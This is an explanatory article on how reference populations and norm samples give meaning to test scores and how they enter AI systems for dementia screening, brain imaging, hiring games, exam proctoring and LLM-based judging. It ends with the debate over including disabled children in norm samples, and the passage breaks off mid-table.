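# Reference populations in AI systems that score human traits

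## How a score gets its meaning from other people

A reference population is the group of people a test taker is compared with. Intelligence tests, personality questionnaires, children's growth charts and screening tests for depression all need one, because a raw score, the number taken directly from the test, means very little by itself. Forty right answers could be excellent or worrying, depending on how other people do. In recent years AI systems have begun to produce similar scores from recorded job interviews, speech samples and home videos of small children.

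Psychologists have detailed rules for choosing and measuring a reference population. Because the choice affects who is labelled slow, gifted, odd or ill, philosophers, disability activists and test developers argue about whether it is a technical matter or a judgement about which human differences count as defects.

### From a raw score to a flag

Take an invented memory test with 80 points, on which a woman of 74 scores 40. A psychologist who wants to interpret that 40 first has to choose a reference population, say all adults in the country between 20 and 40. She cannot test them all, so she tests a norm sample, a smaller number of people who stand for the rest. From their scores she computes the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. Suppose the mean is 50 and the standard deviation 10. The z-score is the distance between the woman's score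 and the mean, in standard deviations:

z = (raw score − mean) / standard deviation = (40 − 50) / 10 = −1

If scores in the population follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 16 per cent of people score below z = −1, which puts the woman at the 16th percentile. The last step is to compare her score with a cut-off, the score at which somebody would treat her differently. A clinic that refers everyone below the 20th percentile to a specialist would refer her.

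If the psychologist instead compares her with people in their seventies, whose mean is 42 and standard deviation is 8, her z-score is (40 − 42) / 8 = −0.25. That puts her at the 40th percentile, and the clinic sends her home.

| | Adults aged 20 to 40 | Adults in their seventies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 42 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 8 |
| z-score for a raw score of 40 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Percentile | 16th | 40th |
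| Raw score at the 20th percentile | 41.6 | 35.3 |
| Referral? | Yes | No |

The mismatch also affects whole groups. A clinic that applied the younger adults' threshold of 41.6 to people in their seventies would refer about 48 per cent of them. If it applied the older group's threshold of 35.3 to the younger adults, it would refer only 7 per cent.

Both comparisons are valid. If the clinic wants to know whether the woman forgets more than most people her age, it should compare her with them. *The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of guidelines for reporting test scores, makes the same point about intelligence tests. Someone selecting high scorers regardless of age needs a reference population that spans the ages, while someone advising on a child's schooling needs other children of the same age. American schools face a similar choice when they pick pupils for gifted programmes.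 According to *National vs Local Norms in Talent Identification*, by the test publisher Riverside Insights, a single national standard leaves some schools with no pupils who qualify and others with a great many. The company recommends local norms for this purpose because, it says, a child's need for special teaching depends on how far the child is from classmates. Separate norms for men and women, or for ethnic groups, are more contentious.

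Publishers often put z-scores into friendlier units. T-scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and IQ scores a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the woman's −1 would become a T-score of 40 or an IQ-style score of 85. This changes only the units. The step to a percentile needs more, because z = −1 matches the 16th percentile only where the scores really do follow the normal curve. Where they do not, the psychologist can count:

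percentile rank = (people at or below the score − half of those exactly at it) / everyone × 100

In an example from the course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores*, 38 of 52 people scored 31 or less, three of them exactly 31. The percentile rank counts only half of those three, so a score of 31 has a rank of 70. The example also shows that the scale can be coarse. A score of 26 has a percentile rank of about 13 and a score of 27 has one of about 28, so one more point would move someone past a cut-off at a percentile rank of 20.

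### The people who stand for everyone else

These calculations depend on the norm sample. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA) rates tests using its *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025), which treats fewer than 200 people as too few for most purposes. With 200, the estimate of the mean is uncertain by about 0.07 standard deviations. This matters little in the middle of the range but can matter a lot at the ends, where most decisions fall, because only about four people in a sample of 200 lie below the 2nd percentile. For decisions with serious consequences, EFPA requires at least 300 people for an "adequate" rating and 1,000 for an "excellent" one, and applies these figures to each norm group separately.

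Recruiting enough people is expensive for tests that cover many ages. Publishers divide their samples into age blocks, and *Norm Block Sample Sizes*, a review of 17 individually administered intelligence tests, found that 47 per cent of the tests fell short of 30 people per block. The smallest blocks were for children of elementary-school age. One remedy is continuous norming, a regression that models how scores change smoothly with age, so that the estimate for each age group also uses information from neighbouring groups. EFPA estimates that eight groups of 70 people can then give the precision of eight groups of 200, provided that the model's assumptions hold.

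A large sample is not necessarily representative. Ideally, everyone in the population would have the same chance of selection, but Timmerman and colleagues explain that developers can rarely manage this because they may have no list of the population, data-protection rules may bar them from using one, and many people refuse to take part. Developers usually fill quotas instead, recruiting until the sample matches the census. For example, the publisher MHS matched the norm sample for its adult ADHD scale to US and Canadian census proportions by age, gender, race or ethnicity, region and education. Quotas cover only the characteristics the developer thought to match, so a sample with the right mix of ages and regions can still lack people who never answer invitations to take tests.

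Some norm groups are hardly designed at all. In personnel selection, according to EFPA, many developers add every applicant to the norm group, so each applicant is compared with whoever happened to apply. EFPA's reviewers also mark down ability tests whose publishers collected the norms on paper but sell the test on screen, unless there is evidence that both versions give equivalent results.

The people who take a test do not always belong to the population used to set its norms. In an example from Timmerman and colleagues, clinicians give a neuropsychological test to people who may have a certain condition, but the test's norms come from people without it. Developers therefore have to decide whom to leave out of the norm sample, and there is disagreement about whether it should include disabled people.

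### What the Testing Standards require

The main professional rules are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association publishes with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The current edition dates from 2014. Norms must refer to clearly described populations, and these must include the people with whom a test's users will ordinarily want to compare their own examinees. The *Standards* give the example that norms from people who already work in an occupation may be unsuitable for interpreting the interests of people who do not. Reports on a norming study must give the population, sampling procedure, participation rate, any weighting, testing dates and precision of the norms.

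As long as a test stays in print, its publisher must also renew the norms often enough for the scores to keep their meaning, or show that the old norms still work. The Standards set no deadline, and reviewers in different countries have set different ones. EFPA rates norms of 20 years or older as inadequate and norms under ten years old as excellent. German reviewers ask for evidence from the last eight years. Dutch reviewers attach a warning after 15 years and declare the norms unusable after 20. Publishers set their own timetables, and Pearson describes renewal every five to ten years as typical of the industry.

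A dispute in American schools in the 1980s shows how old norms can affect what "above average" means. Education Week (1987) reported an estimate by a critic, Dr. Cannell, that 90 per cent of school districts and 70 per cent of pupils scored above the average on nationally normed tests. He accused the publishers of setting norms artificially low so they could sell good news to superintendents, and said teachers were drilling material they knew would be tested. The publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill answered that pupils really had improved. *Pupil Gains Not Just Mythical, Test Publisher Says Study Shows* (Rothman, 1988) describes the company's study, in which pupils in 1987 scored on average 14 percentile points higher in mathematics and 6.63 higher in reading than a comparison group from 1981. The two sides disagreed about why scores had gone up, but on either account pupils could be "above average"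 because they were being compared with earlier pupils.

In August 2025 Pearson introduced new norms for its aimswebPlus reading tests. Pupils in most grades now score lower than their predecessors did, so the same raw score earns a higher rank. Pearson's *Updates to Norms for Early Literacy and Reading Measures and Composites* (2025) reports an average rise of 8.9 percentile points, though the ranks of some kindergarten scores rose by 23 points and others fell by 22. The cut-offs for low, moderate and high risk also moved, so a child who reads as well as a child did the year before may be placed in a different risk category.

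A new edition of the Standards is in preparation, and the 2014 edition applies until it is finished. NCME surveyed its members about the revision in early 2023, and Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025), in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, counted 24 comments asking for coverage of AI, machine learning or automation. Only 69 of roughly 1,700 people sent usable answers, so the count is weak evidence of what the profession wants. In June 2024, the three associations appointed the committee that is writing the revision (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). At AERA's 2026 annual meeting, members could hear about and comment on major changes to the chapters on psychological, workplace and educational testing. The committee for the 2014 edition first met in 2009, five years before publication, so the current pace is not unusual.

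### Where to draw the line

A developer can set a cut-off directly from the reference population's scores. Timmerman and colleagues describe how this is typically done for the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire, a screening tool for psychosocial problems in children and adolescents. The 10 per cent of children with the most extreme scores count as "abnormal", the next 10 per cent as "borderline" and the remaining 80 per cent as "normal". When such norms are new, one child in ten is therefore classed as abnormal, however well or badly the country's children are doing. Timmerman and colleagues accept a percentile cut-off as a sign of something more than rank only if the developer can support it, for example with figures on how common the problem is. They think the usual IQ bands lack that support and so describe only a person's standing relative to others.

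They prefer to check the test against an independent criterion, such as a full clinical diagnosis. Two figures summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 children in a school district have a condition, and a test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. The test finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 children it flags, or 30 per cent, have the condition. In a specialist clinic where half of 1,000 children have it, the same test would flag 450, and 400 of them, or 89 per cent, would have it. A cut-off that works well in a clinic can produce mostly false alarms in a school, so Timmerman and colleagues want developers to examine it in a range of settings.

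Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. AERA's Standards give the example of a licensing exam. If the examiners lower the pass mark, more unqualified people get a licence, and if they raise it, more qualified people are refused one. A better test reduces both errors, but no statistic can determine how many qualified people it is acceptable to refuse in order to keep out one dangerous practitioner. The Standards acknowledge that cut-offs embody value judgements as well as technical and empirical considerations, and therefore require the people who set them to document how they did so.

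The probability that a person has an impairment usually rises gradually as the score gets worse, without a jump at the cut-off, and people close to the cut-off run a relatively high risk of being misclassified. Timmerman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range around each score, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval.

### Other people, a fixed requirement, or oneself

Z-scores and percentiles are norm-referenced, meaning they give a person's standing in a reference population. A criterion-referenced score shows whether a person meets a fixed requirement, regardless of how others perform. Qualifying exams for doctors and airline pilots are criterion-referenced, so all the candidates may pass, or none. Another example, given by the education policy centre NEPC, is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US survey of school achievement that sorts results into basic,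 proficient and advanced.

In practice, norm-referencing and criterion-referencing overlap. AERA's Standards point out that once a state publishes how many of its eighth-graders reached each level, a pupil's level also reveals that pupil's rank. An employer who takes the best 50 applicants uses a norm-referenced cut-off, even if it tells them they "passed" or "failed", because the result depends on who else applied. An obvious weakness of norm-referencing for schools is that a rank has no direct connection with what the curriculum asks pupils to learn. Criterion-referencing makes that connection, but Meadows et al. (2025) judge that it works better in theory than in practice. Somebody has to write the requirement, which is hard to do without some idea of what people can usually manage.

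A within-person baseline avoids both problems by comparing people with their own earlier measurements. After a brain injury, Timmerman and colleagues write, the ideal comparison is the patient's level before it. Healthy people of similar age and background serve as the comparison only because that earlier level is generally unknown. Suppose the woman with 40 points on the memory test had scored 60 ten years earlier. She would have lost a great deal, even though she is at a comfortable 40th percentile among people in their seventies. If she had always scored about 40, the clinic could stop worrying, even though younger adults score far higher.

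The method needs an earlier measurement of the same person, and repeating the same questions can bias the estimate of change because people may remember them. It also can't detect a lifelong trait. A child who has always spoken little shows no decline, so calling that a delay requires comparing the child with other children.

### "Normative" and the average man

Testers and philosophers use the word "normative" differently. In testing it means "taken from the norm sample", so normative data are the scores of the people in that sample. In philosophy it means "about what ought to be". If a test shows that a girl talks less than 95 per cent of children her age, that finding is normative in the testers' sense. A claim that she ought to talk more is normative in the philosophers' sense, and it needs a further premise, such as that her silence harms her, which no amount of data from the norm sample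 can supply. A label such as "abnormal" makes this premise easy to overlook, because in ordinary speech the word means both "rare" and "wrong".

Part of the confusion goes back to the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet. Astronomers knew that repeated measurements of a star's position form a bell-shaped curve around the true position, and they treated the average as the best estimate and deviations from it as error. In 1835 Quetelet proposed the "average man" as an object of study, and in the 1840s he showed that the chest measurements of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers formed the same curve. He interpreted the differences between soldiers as errors too, as though each soldier were an imperfect copy of one true man. He wrote that someone with all the qualities of the average man of his time would represent everything great, good and beautiful. But the analogy fails because the soldiers'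 chest sizes, unlike measurements of a star, do not vary around a true value.

The English scientist Francis Galton used the normal curve but rejected the idea that the average was an ideal. He called the middle of the distribution "mediocrity", regarded falling below it as a deficiency, and cared most about the people far above it. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he sorted men into grades of ability by their distance from the average. In 1884 he measured more than 9,000 visitors at an exhibition in London, and soon afterwards he proposed percentiles to express where each person stood. He also gave eugenics its name, and campaigned for the able to have more children and the less able fewer.

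Ordinary tests still reflect both ways of thinking. A reading test flags only low scores, as Galton's ranking would, while a growth chart alerts a doctor to very tall children as well as very short ones.

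## Where the reference population sits inside an AI system

A psychologist who looks up a percentile can see which population the norm table describes. In an AI system, the reference population may be harder to find. Most AI systems that score traits contain a machine-learning model, a program whose internal numbers a computer adjusts until its outputs fit a set of examples. Those examples come from particular people, and developers often compare a new person's score with the scores of a different group. A group can therefore become the standard for everyone else at several points, and developers do not always call it a reference population.

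At each of these points, it matters who picked the group, whether the person being scored can find out who is in it, and when a difference from the group starts to count as worse.

### A norm table after the scoring

The simplest arrangement uses AI only to score the answers and leaves the comparison to an ordinary norm table. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which screens Cantonese speakers aged 60 and over for Alzheimer's disease. People answer standard test questions aloud, for example by naming as many animals as they can in a minute or recalling a list of 16 words half an hour after hearing it. A large language model picks the relevant answers out of the transcript, and ordinary code counts them. When the language model also did the counting, agreement with human scorers on the ten-minute recall test fell from 94 per cent to 28 per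 cent.

The system then looks up the totals in tables for the person's age and schooling. Six of the tasks give a total out of 13, with a cut-off at the 16th percentile, or roughly z = −1. A woman of 75 who scores 8 is above the cut-off of 6.5 if she had at most three years of schooling, and below the cut-off of 9.5 if she had more than twelve. The system also flags anyone more than one standard deviation below the mean on either of two delayed-recall tests, which makes three cut-offs in all. If the norms are right, about 16 per cent of healthy people fall below each cut-off, and between 16 and 48 per cent fall below at least one. Clinicians use these cut-offs to look for mild cognitive impairment, but the system's label is Alzheimer's disease.

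Norms for Hong Kong already existed for the word-recall test and for the full 30-point version of the other test, but not for its 13 spoken points. Kang and colleagues tried three ways of producing the missing norms. They computed them from 536 healthy people in their own recordings, multiplied the published norms by 13/30, and used regression to estimate how the short test relates to the long one. They chose multiplication, partly because it gave the best accuracy, 82.4 per cent against 81.8 for both alternatives, a difference of less than one person in a test set of 68. Multiplying also assumes that healthy people lose points on the spoken questions at the same rate as on the questions the short version leaves out, such as drawing a clock. One row of the resulting table, for people of 80 and over with more than six years of schooling, is based on 21 people, far below the 200 that EFPA expects.

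A patient or her doctor could at least look all this up, because the table is published. It is also easy to see when a low score starts to count as worse. Anyone who marks the test already counts remembering more words as better, and the cut-off only sets how few words are too few.

LENA is a small recorder that a toddler wears in a vest. Its software estimates how many words adults speak near the child in a day and, according to the help page LENA's *Adult Words*, converts the count into a percentile in an age-matched norm sample. *The LENA Natural Language Study* (Gilkerson and Richards, 2008) reports that the norms come from 329 children in English-speaking homes around Denver and exclude children with a diagnosed delay or disability. Mothers without a high-school diploma made up 14 per cent of the sample, compared with 22 per cent in the census. The children averaged 106 on the Preschool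 Language Scale, a test with a mean of 100, so LENA's 50th percentile may be slightly above the national median. LENA gives no percentiles for classroom recordings because its norms come mostly from homes. A low percentile for adult words reflects how much the adults near the child speak, and it is not enough to determine whether that is bad for the child.

### A normative model

A norm table needs enough people in every row. A normative model (in the testers' sense of "normative") does away with the rows. It uses regression, as continuous norming does, to predict the value expected of a person with given characteristics. The method has spread quickly in brain imaging. Maccioni, Giacomel and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Neuroimaging Meets Normative Modelling*, counted 44 studies that applied it in 2024, an increase of 67 per cent. For brain scans the characteristics are usually age,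 sex and the scanner, and the result is a deviation score:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is that of healthy people with the same characteristics. Suppose a model expects the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to be 2.50 mm thick at a certain spot in a woman of 40. Her hospital's scanner reads 0.10 mm too high, so the expected reading becomes 2.60 mm. The standard deviation is 0.12 mm, and the scan shows 2.33 mm:

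z = (2.33 − 2.60) / 0.12 = −2.25

About one healthy woman in 80 would have a lower reading. If the hospital had forgotten to correct for the scanner, the result would have been (2.33 − 2.50) / 0.12 = −1.42, and about one healthy woman in 13 would have a lower result.

The scanner correction uses a second reference population, a small group of healthy people scanned on the same machine. Alyas, Horsley and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging*, tested how much this group matters in patients with epilepsy. They corrected the model once with 30 healthy people from the patients' own scanner and once with 30 from a different scanner. The resulting patterns of thickening and thinning were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.09. Using healthy people of the wrong age or mostly the wrong sex changed the pattern much less (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 with the properly matched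 result).

For one of their patients, a woman of 19, two methods gave very different results. When the researchers compared her directly with 20 local healthy people, adjusting for age and sex, her cortex seemed thicker than expected in many places. When they used the same 20 people only to correct a large model for the scanner, it seemed thinner than expected in many places. The second result is more believable, because 20 people are too few to show how the cortex changes with age.

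The expected values come from a much larger group of people, which the doctor using the model normally does not choose. *Evidence for embracing normative modeling* (Rutherford, Barkema and colleagues, 2023) offers models of brain structure fitted to data from about 58,000 people, which other researchers can run through a website. The team also fitted models of how brain regions work together to data from about 22,000 people, leaving out anyone with a known psychiatric diagnosis. Studies like this list their datasets, so a determined patient who knew which model her clinic used could trace the population.

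In these models, a positive z means a thicker cortex than average and a negative z means a thinner one. Neither sign has any moral or medical meaning. Bethlehem and Marquand (2020), in *How normative modeling can reframe autism's heterogeneity*, insist that deviating from the norm does not make anyone "deviant" or "abnormal". Other researchers use terms that treat a difference as a defect. Maccioni and colleagues explain that researchers commonly set a threshold on both sides, often at 2 or 2.6, and interpret anything beyond it as a significant "alteration". Alyas and colleagues call their pictures of z-scores "abnormality maps".

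Thresholds also flag healthy people. A widely used atlas divides the cortex into 68 regions. If the scores follow the normal curve, 4.6 per cent of them fall above 2 or below −2, so a healthy person has about three extreme regions on average. With a threshold of 2.6, the average drops below one. An extreme region, like a low percentile, is therefore not by itself a sign of illness.

### A network trained only on healthy people

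Thickness at one spot is a single number, but a whole scan contains millions, and it may be unclear which of them matter. Some researchers therefore train a neural network called an autoencoder. One half compresses a scan into a short code, and the other half tries to rebuild the scan from that code. The researchers train it only on scans of healthy brains, so it becomes good at rebuilding those. They then feed in a patient's scan and use the reconstruction error, which is how much the rebuilt scan differs from the original, as the score.

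Suppose the error averages 0.020 for healthy people, with a standard deviation of 0.004. A patient whose scan gives an error of 0.032 is three standard deviations above the healthy average. According to a review by Maccioni and colleagues, researchers usually rescale the error against the healthy group in this way. They cite Pinaya and colleagues, who used a version of the method on dementia in 2021, but only about 11 per cent of the studies in the review used deep learning.

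A z-score for thickness shows whether the cortex is thick or thin, but total reconstruction error shows only how unusual the scan is. A tumour would raise the error, but so might an old injury that causes no trouble, a harmless fold in an odd place, or movement during the scan. Researchers decide what counts as "worse" before any patient is scanned, when they choose to train on healthy people and treat poor reconstruction as a sign of illness. That inference is reliable only if the healthy group is varied enough. If it contains few people over 85, the network may reconstruct their brains poorly and make them look ill because of their age.

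Training on healthy people alone also works with other kinds of error. *Neuropsychiatric Deviations From Normative Profiles* (April 2026) describes a network that predicts a person's score on a questionnaire about psychiatric symptoms from a brain scan. The researchers trained it on 345 examinations, all from people with normal biological markers who had not gone on to develop Alzheimer's disease. When a new person's symptoms differ from the prediction, they treat the gap as a possible early sign of the disease. Selecting this reference population requires waiting to see who stays well. The separation was also imperfect, because the researchers picked the final version of the network by its errors on a validation set that included 14 examinations from people who did develop the disease.

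The paper identifies the training group, but the finished network does not list it, so a clinic that received only the software could not work out whose brains had set the standard.

### A diagnosed group and a comparison group

Many medical AI systems learn from two groups, one with a diagnosis and one without. Rutherford and colleagues distinguished people with schizophrenia from healthy controls using a support vector machine, a method for finding the boundary that separates two groups by the widest possible gap. Their analysis of cortical thickness used data from two studies, with 124 and 89 people. A new person is classified by which side of the boundary they fall on. The controls act as the reference population even though no step computes an expected value, because shifting the controls' measurements would move the boundary.

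The two studies excluded anyone with a neurological disorder, an intellectual disability, a severe head injury or a recent substance addiction. This makes sense for research on schizophrenia, since any of these could affect the brain on its own. But some patients in a clinic have these conditions, and the classifier would have to put them in one of its two categories, as it would a patient with bipolar disorder.

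Such a system can depend on more than one reference population. The classifier worked better on deviation scores from the normative model than on the raw measurements, so the best results depended on the 58,000 people in the model's reference sample as well as on the controls.

A classifier's training data already defines what counts as worse, because each person has a label and one label names an illness. Clinicians usually assign the labels, but researchers can also produce them by formula. *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026) tests this for a model that estimates cognitive impairment from speech. In one strategy, the researchers convert cognitive test scores to z-scores using the mean and standard deviation of the healthy controls. They label people above −1.5 as normal, those at −2.5 or below as substantially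 impaired, and those in between as mildly impaired. They describe these labels as starting points for training, not as diagnoses.

If the controls average 27 points with a standard deviation of 2, the "mild" band runs from 22 to 24, and a man who scores 25 is classified as normal. If the researchers had instead recruited healthier or better-educated volunteers, who averaged 28 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the band would run from 24.25 to 25.75, and the same man would be classified as mildly impaired. The speech model would learn to classify people who talk like him as impaired. Testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the test labels depend on the same controls.

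*Construction of a classification model for dementia among Brazilian adults* (2026), a study of people aged 50 and over, shows how much judgement goes into choosing "healthy" people. The researchers excluded people with depression or many depressive symptoms, and people who reported trouble with everyday tasks such as managing money or medicines. They then used regression to adjust for age, sex and education, and used the standardised differences to decide who was cognitively impaired. Each exclusion has a reason, but if depression lowers scores on cognitive tests, leaving depressed people out raises the standard, and a depressed person without dementia becomes more likely to fall short of it.

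### Current employees

A hiring model's standard can come from people who already do the job well. The company pymetrics, whose product now belongs to the recruitment firm Harver, asks applicants to play twelve short games based on psychological experiments. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company builds a model for each employer. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, and the other four, from Northeastern University, carried out the audit.

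The employer picks its best performers in the role, typically 50 to 100 people, to play the games. For comparison, pymetrics selects a second group from its database of more than two million players to resemble the likely applicants. A support vector machine learns to distinguish the two groups. The model then scores each applicant and sorts the scores by percentile. Applicants at or above the 70th percentile are usually rated "Highly Recommended", those from the 50th up to the 70th "Recommended", and those below the 50th "Not Recommended".

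The games are supposed to have no winners or losers, so a difference in play doesn't count for or against an applicant until the employer names its best staff. A game might measure how long people hesitate before taking a risk. If a bank's best employees hesitate for longer than most people and a sales firm's hesitate for less, an applicant who hesitates for a long time will gain points at the bank and lose them at the sales firm. Whether her hesitation counts as a strength depends on how each employer has rated its staff in the past.

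Smaller choices in data cleaning also favour typical players. Pymetrics replaces missing values with the median and moves any value outside its accepted range for a game to the nearest edge of that range. Both are common statistical practices, and they make unusual players look slightly more typical than they are.

Applicants can learn something about a hiring tool's results but very little about the standard it scores them against. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools and a public summary of each audit. The summary that accompanies pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* covers more than 280,000 applicants from 2024 and gives pass rates by sex and race, but not by disability or age. The summary describes an applicant's percentile as a rank "against a validated model". About 54 per cent of the applicants scored above the 50th percentile, which suggests that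 the percentiles are based on a group other than these applicants.

The audits check whether hiring models meet the "four-fifths rule" in US hiring guidelines, under which each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The Northeastern auditors found that pymetrics built its models to meet this rule. A model can meet it and still favour people who resemble the present staff, because the rule only compares pass rates between sexes and between races. Legal complaints about hiring tests also raise other issues, particularly disability.

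### The other people taking the exam

Some systems have no fixed reference population and compare each person with the others being scored. Proctorio sells software that monitors students during online exams through their webcams, microphones and browsers. In an FAQ, Proctorio (2020) denied that its software dictates what normal behaviour is. It said the software flags behaviour for its "stark irregularity" compared with other exam attempts, which makes the other students the reference population.

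According to *How to understand the proctoring report*, a guide for teachers by MeasureUp, a company that uses the software, teachers see a "suspicion level" for each student as a percentage. They can set how heavily each kind of behaviour counts and switch on "abnormalities", which highlight statistically significant differences between one student and the rest of the class. By default, only the technical abnormalities are on.

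A student's score in such a comparison depends on the rest of the class. Suppose the software used z-scores, and students in one exam looked away from the screen 12 times on average, with a standard deviation of 4. A student with a tic who looked away 26 times would have a z-score of 3.5. In another exam, where everyone draws diagrams on paper, the average might be 25 and the standard deviation 6, so the same count would give a z-score of less than 0.2. If most of a class were reading answers off the wall, the honest students would have the unusual scores.

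Small classes also limit how high a student can score, because her own behaviour is part of the class average and widens the standard deviation. In a class of n people, the highest possible z-score is (n − 1) / √n. For a class of five that is 1.79, so nobody could pass a cut-off of 2.

The patent *Systems and methods for assessing data collected by automated proctoring* claims a method that gives points to suspicious events and adjusts them by how long each event lasted. The adjustment can use the duration alone, the duration as a share of the exam, or the duration compared with a baseline from other test takers, and only the last needs a reference population.

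Proctorio defends its software by saying that people make all the decisions. Proctorio (2021) told six US senators in a letter that the software does not determine whether anyone cheated, that the customer controls the weights, and that instructors can look at the raw recordings. Its later blog post, *Where Machines Assist, Humans Decide*, adds that the suspicion level stays at zero unless an administrator changes it. On this account, unusual behaviour becomes suspicious only when the instructor gives it weight. This fairly describes who holds the controls, but Proctorio also says in the letter that the software can propose a ranking of students for review. Unusual students may therefore be reviewed more closely than the rest, which makes any suspicious behaviour of theirs more likely to be found.

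This reference population consists of whoever enrolled, so nobody really chose it. A student knows roughly who her classmates are but cannot check how she compares with them. Proctorio has said that only instructors and approved administrators can see the exam data.

### The people behind a language model

A large language model can also do the judging itself. An employer might give it a job interview transcript and ask it to rate the applicant's warmth from 1 to 5. The rating depends on the text the model learned from, which a great many people wrote, and on the developer's later adjustments, which used feedback from people who rated the model's answers. These writers and raters act as a reference population, although nobody selected them for that purpose or computed a mean or standard deviation from them. Developers rarely publish enough about them for an applicant or employer to find out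 who they were.

Researchers have tried to work out whose norms such models reproduce. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models can make human responses look less varied than they are, pass on culturally skewed social norms, and exaggerate or understate the effects that appear in human samples. The loss of variety could matter a good deal for people with unusual manners. Ten human interviewers may disagree about a man who avoids eye contact and answers in single words, and some may like him, but a model that reproduces only the most common reaction gives him that reaction every time.

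Averaging several models might cancel out these quirks. The study's design allows a check, because it runs several models repeatedly and compares their combined ratings with a human benchmark. The study also cites work showing that models differ in reliability as judges, which is a reason for caution about simple averages. Averaging also cannot add the views of people who are missing from every model's training data.

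*Whose Norms?* (2026) uses a more direct method. The researchers ask people what they would do in a social situation with two possible actions, and what most people would consider appropriate. They ask language models the same questions, telling them to answer either as a person of a given background from a given country or "as yourself". A language model has no country, so its answers "as yourself" show which norms it uses when nobody specifies any. Comparing those answers with the answers of people from different countries shows whose norms they resemble. An employer who asks an AI system to rate warmth without saying by whose standards is also relying on the system's default norms.

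Written instructions do not always make a language model score as a human assessor would. The Cantonese screening system asks a model to mark answers to a question about what a train and a bicycle have in common. The instructions list "transportation" as a correct answer and "move" as a wrong one. Yet Kang and colleagues report a case in which the model accepted "both can move", which the human assessor thought too general. In another case, a person said that both use wheels to move. The assessor and the model both gave credit, but the model reversed its mark in a second round of checking. On this task the system agreed with the human scores 82 per cent of the time.

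That task at least had a human score to compare with. A critic can accept a measurement of cortical thickness and dispute the threshold, but a warmth rating of 2 out of 5 is already a judgment, with no neutral measurement to accept. The developer could have the model rate several hundred people from a known population and report each applicant's percentile among them. Applicants would then know whom they had been compared with, although the ratings would still depend on the model's concept of warmth.

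## Whether disabled people belong in the norm sample

Speech-language therapists and test developers have disagreed since at least 1996 about whether children with language impairments belong in the norm samples of paper tests. These children have serious difficulty learning to speak or understand, and in one American study they made up 7.4 per cent of kindergarten children. A therapist who suspects an impairment usually gives the child a norm-referenced test. Developers who train a network only on healthy brains have taken a side in the same argument, perhaps without knowing it.

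### Cutting off the low end

T. U. McFadden argued in 1996 that disabled people belong in the norm sample. Peña, Spaulding and Plante (2006) summarise her argument before disputing it in *The Composition of Normative Groups and Diagnostic Decision Making*. Scores in the general population follow a bell-shaped curve with impaired children at the low end, so leaving them out cuts that end off. The lowest scorers among the remaining children then look extreme, and therapists label them impaired although their development is typical. Impaired children also look worse than they are, because they are compared only with children who score higher. Supporters of inclusion also appeal to fairness. Developers include minority children in the norm samples of tests meant for them, and disabled children seem to have the same claim.

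An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 74 of every 1,000 children are impaired, and that they are the 74 lowest scorers. If the norm sample represents everyone, a cut-off of −1.14 standard deviations, which researchers have used to identify language impairment, flags 127 children, including all 74 who are impaired. If the developer leaves the impaired children out of the sample, the mean rises, the standard deviation shrinks by 13 per cent, and the same cut-off flags 200 children. The 73 extra children are all typical, so the exclusion adds only false positives.

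Peña and colleagues answer that impaired children are not the lowest scorers. They rely on a review of 43 language tests by Spaulding, Plante and Farinella (2006), *Eligibility Criteria for Language Impairment*, which found that impaired children scored on average 1.34 standard deviations below the norm sample, with a wide overlap between the groups. If impaired children's scores vary as much as other children's, more than a third of them score above −1 standard deviation. Leaving impaired children out of the norm sample therefore removes scores from the middle of the curve as well as the low end.

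*Developmental Language Disorder as a Multidimensional Neurodevelopmental Spectrum* cites research that found no separate category of impaired children, only language skills that vary by degree. This weakens McFadden's premise but does not quite refute it. If the research is right, somebody has to decide where impairment begins, and children just on either side of the line will have very similar language skills.

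The fairness argument has a different weakness. The South Carolina Department of Education's *Standardized Assessment Support Document* bars schools from using a standard score to decide eligibility when the norm sample does not reflect the student, and gives the example of a Russian child. That child may score low because of her background, which the therapist does not want to mistake for an impairment, whereas an impaired child scores low because of the impairment the therapist is looking for.

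### Missed children and mislabelled children

Peña and colleagues looked at 32 published tests. The manuals of 13 stated that the norm sample excluded children with disabilities. The developers of the other 19 had either included such children on purpose or not kept them out, which the researchers call mixed norms. Impaired children scored closer to the norm sample on the tests with mixed norms. One would expect this, because impaired children in the sample pull its average towards their own. But the tests differ in their questions too. One of the 13, the Rice/Wexler Test of Early Grammatical Impairment, concentrates on grammar that impaired children find hard, so it might separate the groups well whatever its norm sample.

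A simulation removes that complication. The researchers generated scores for 2,000 children on a computer, 148 of them impaired, and computed the norms twice from the same scores, first with all the children and then without the 148. With all 2,000, the mean was 101.10 and the standard deviation 14.52, so a cut-off 1.14 standard deviations below the mean fell at a score of 84.55. Without the 148, the mean was 102.94 and the standard deviation 13.40, and the cut-off rose to 87.66.

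| | Cut-off −1.14, mixed norms | Cut-off −1.14, impaired children left out | Cut-off −1.5, mixed norms | Cut-off −1.5, impaired children left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.1% | 96.6% | 59.5% | 73.6% |
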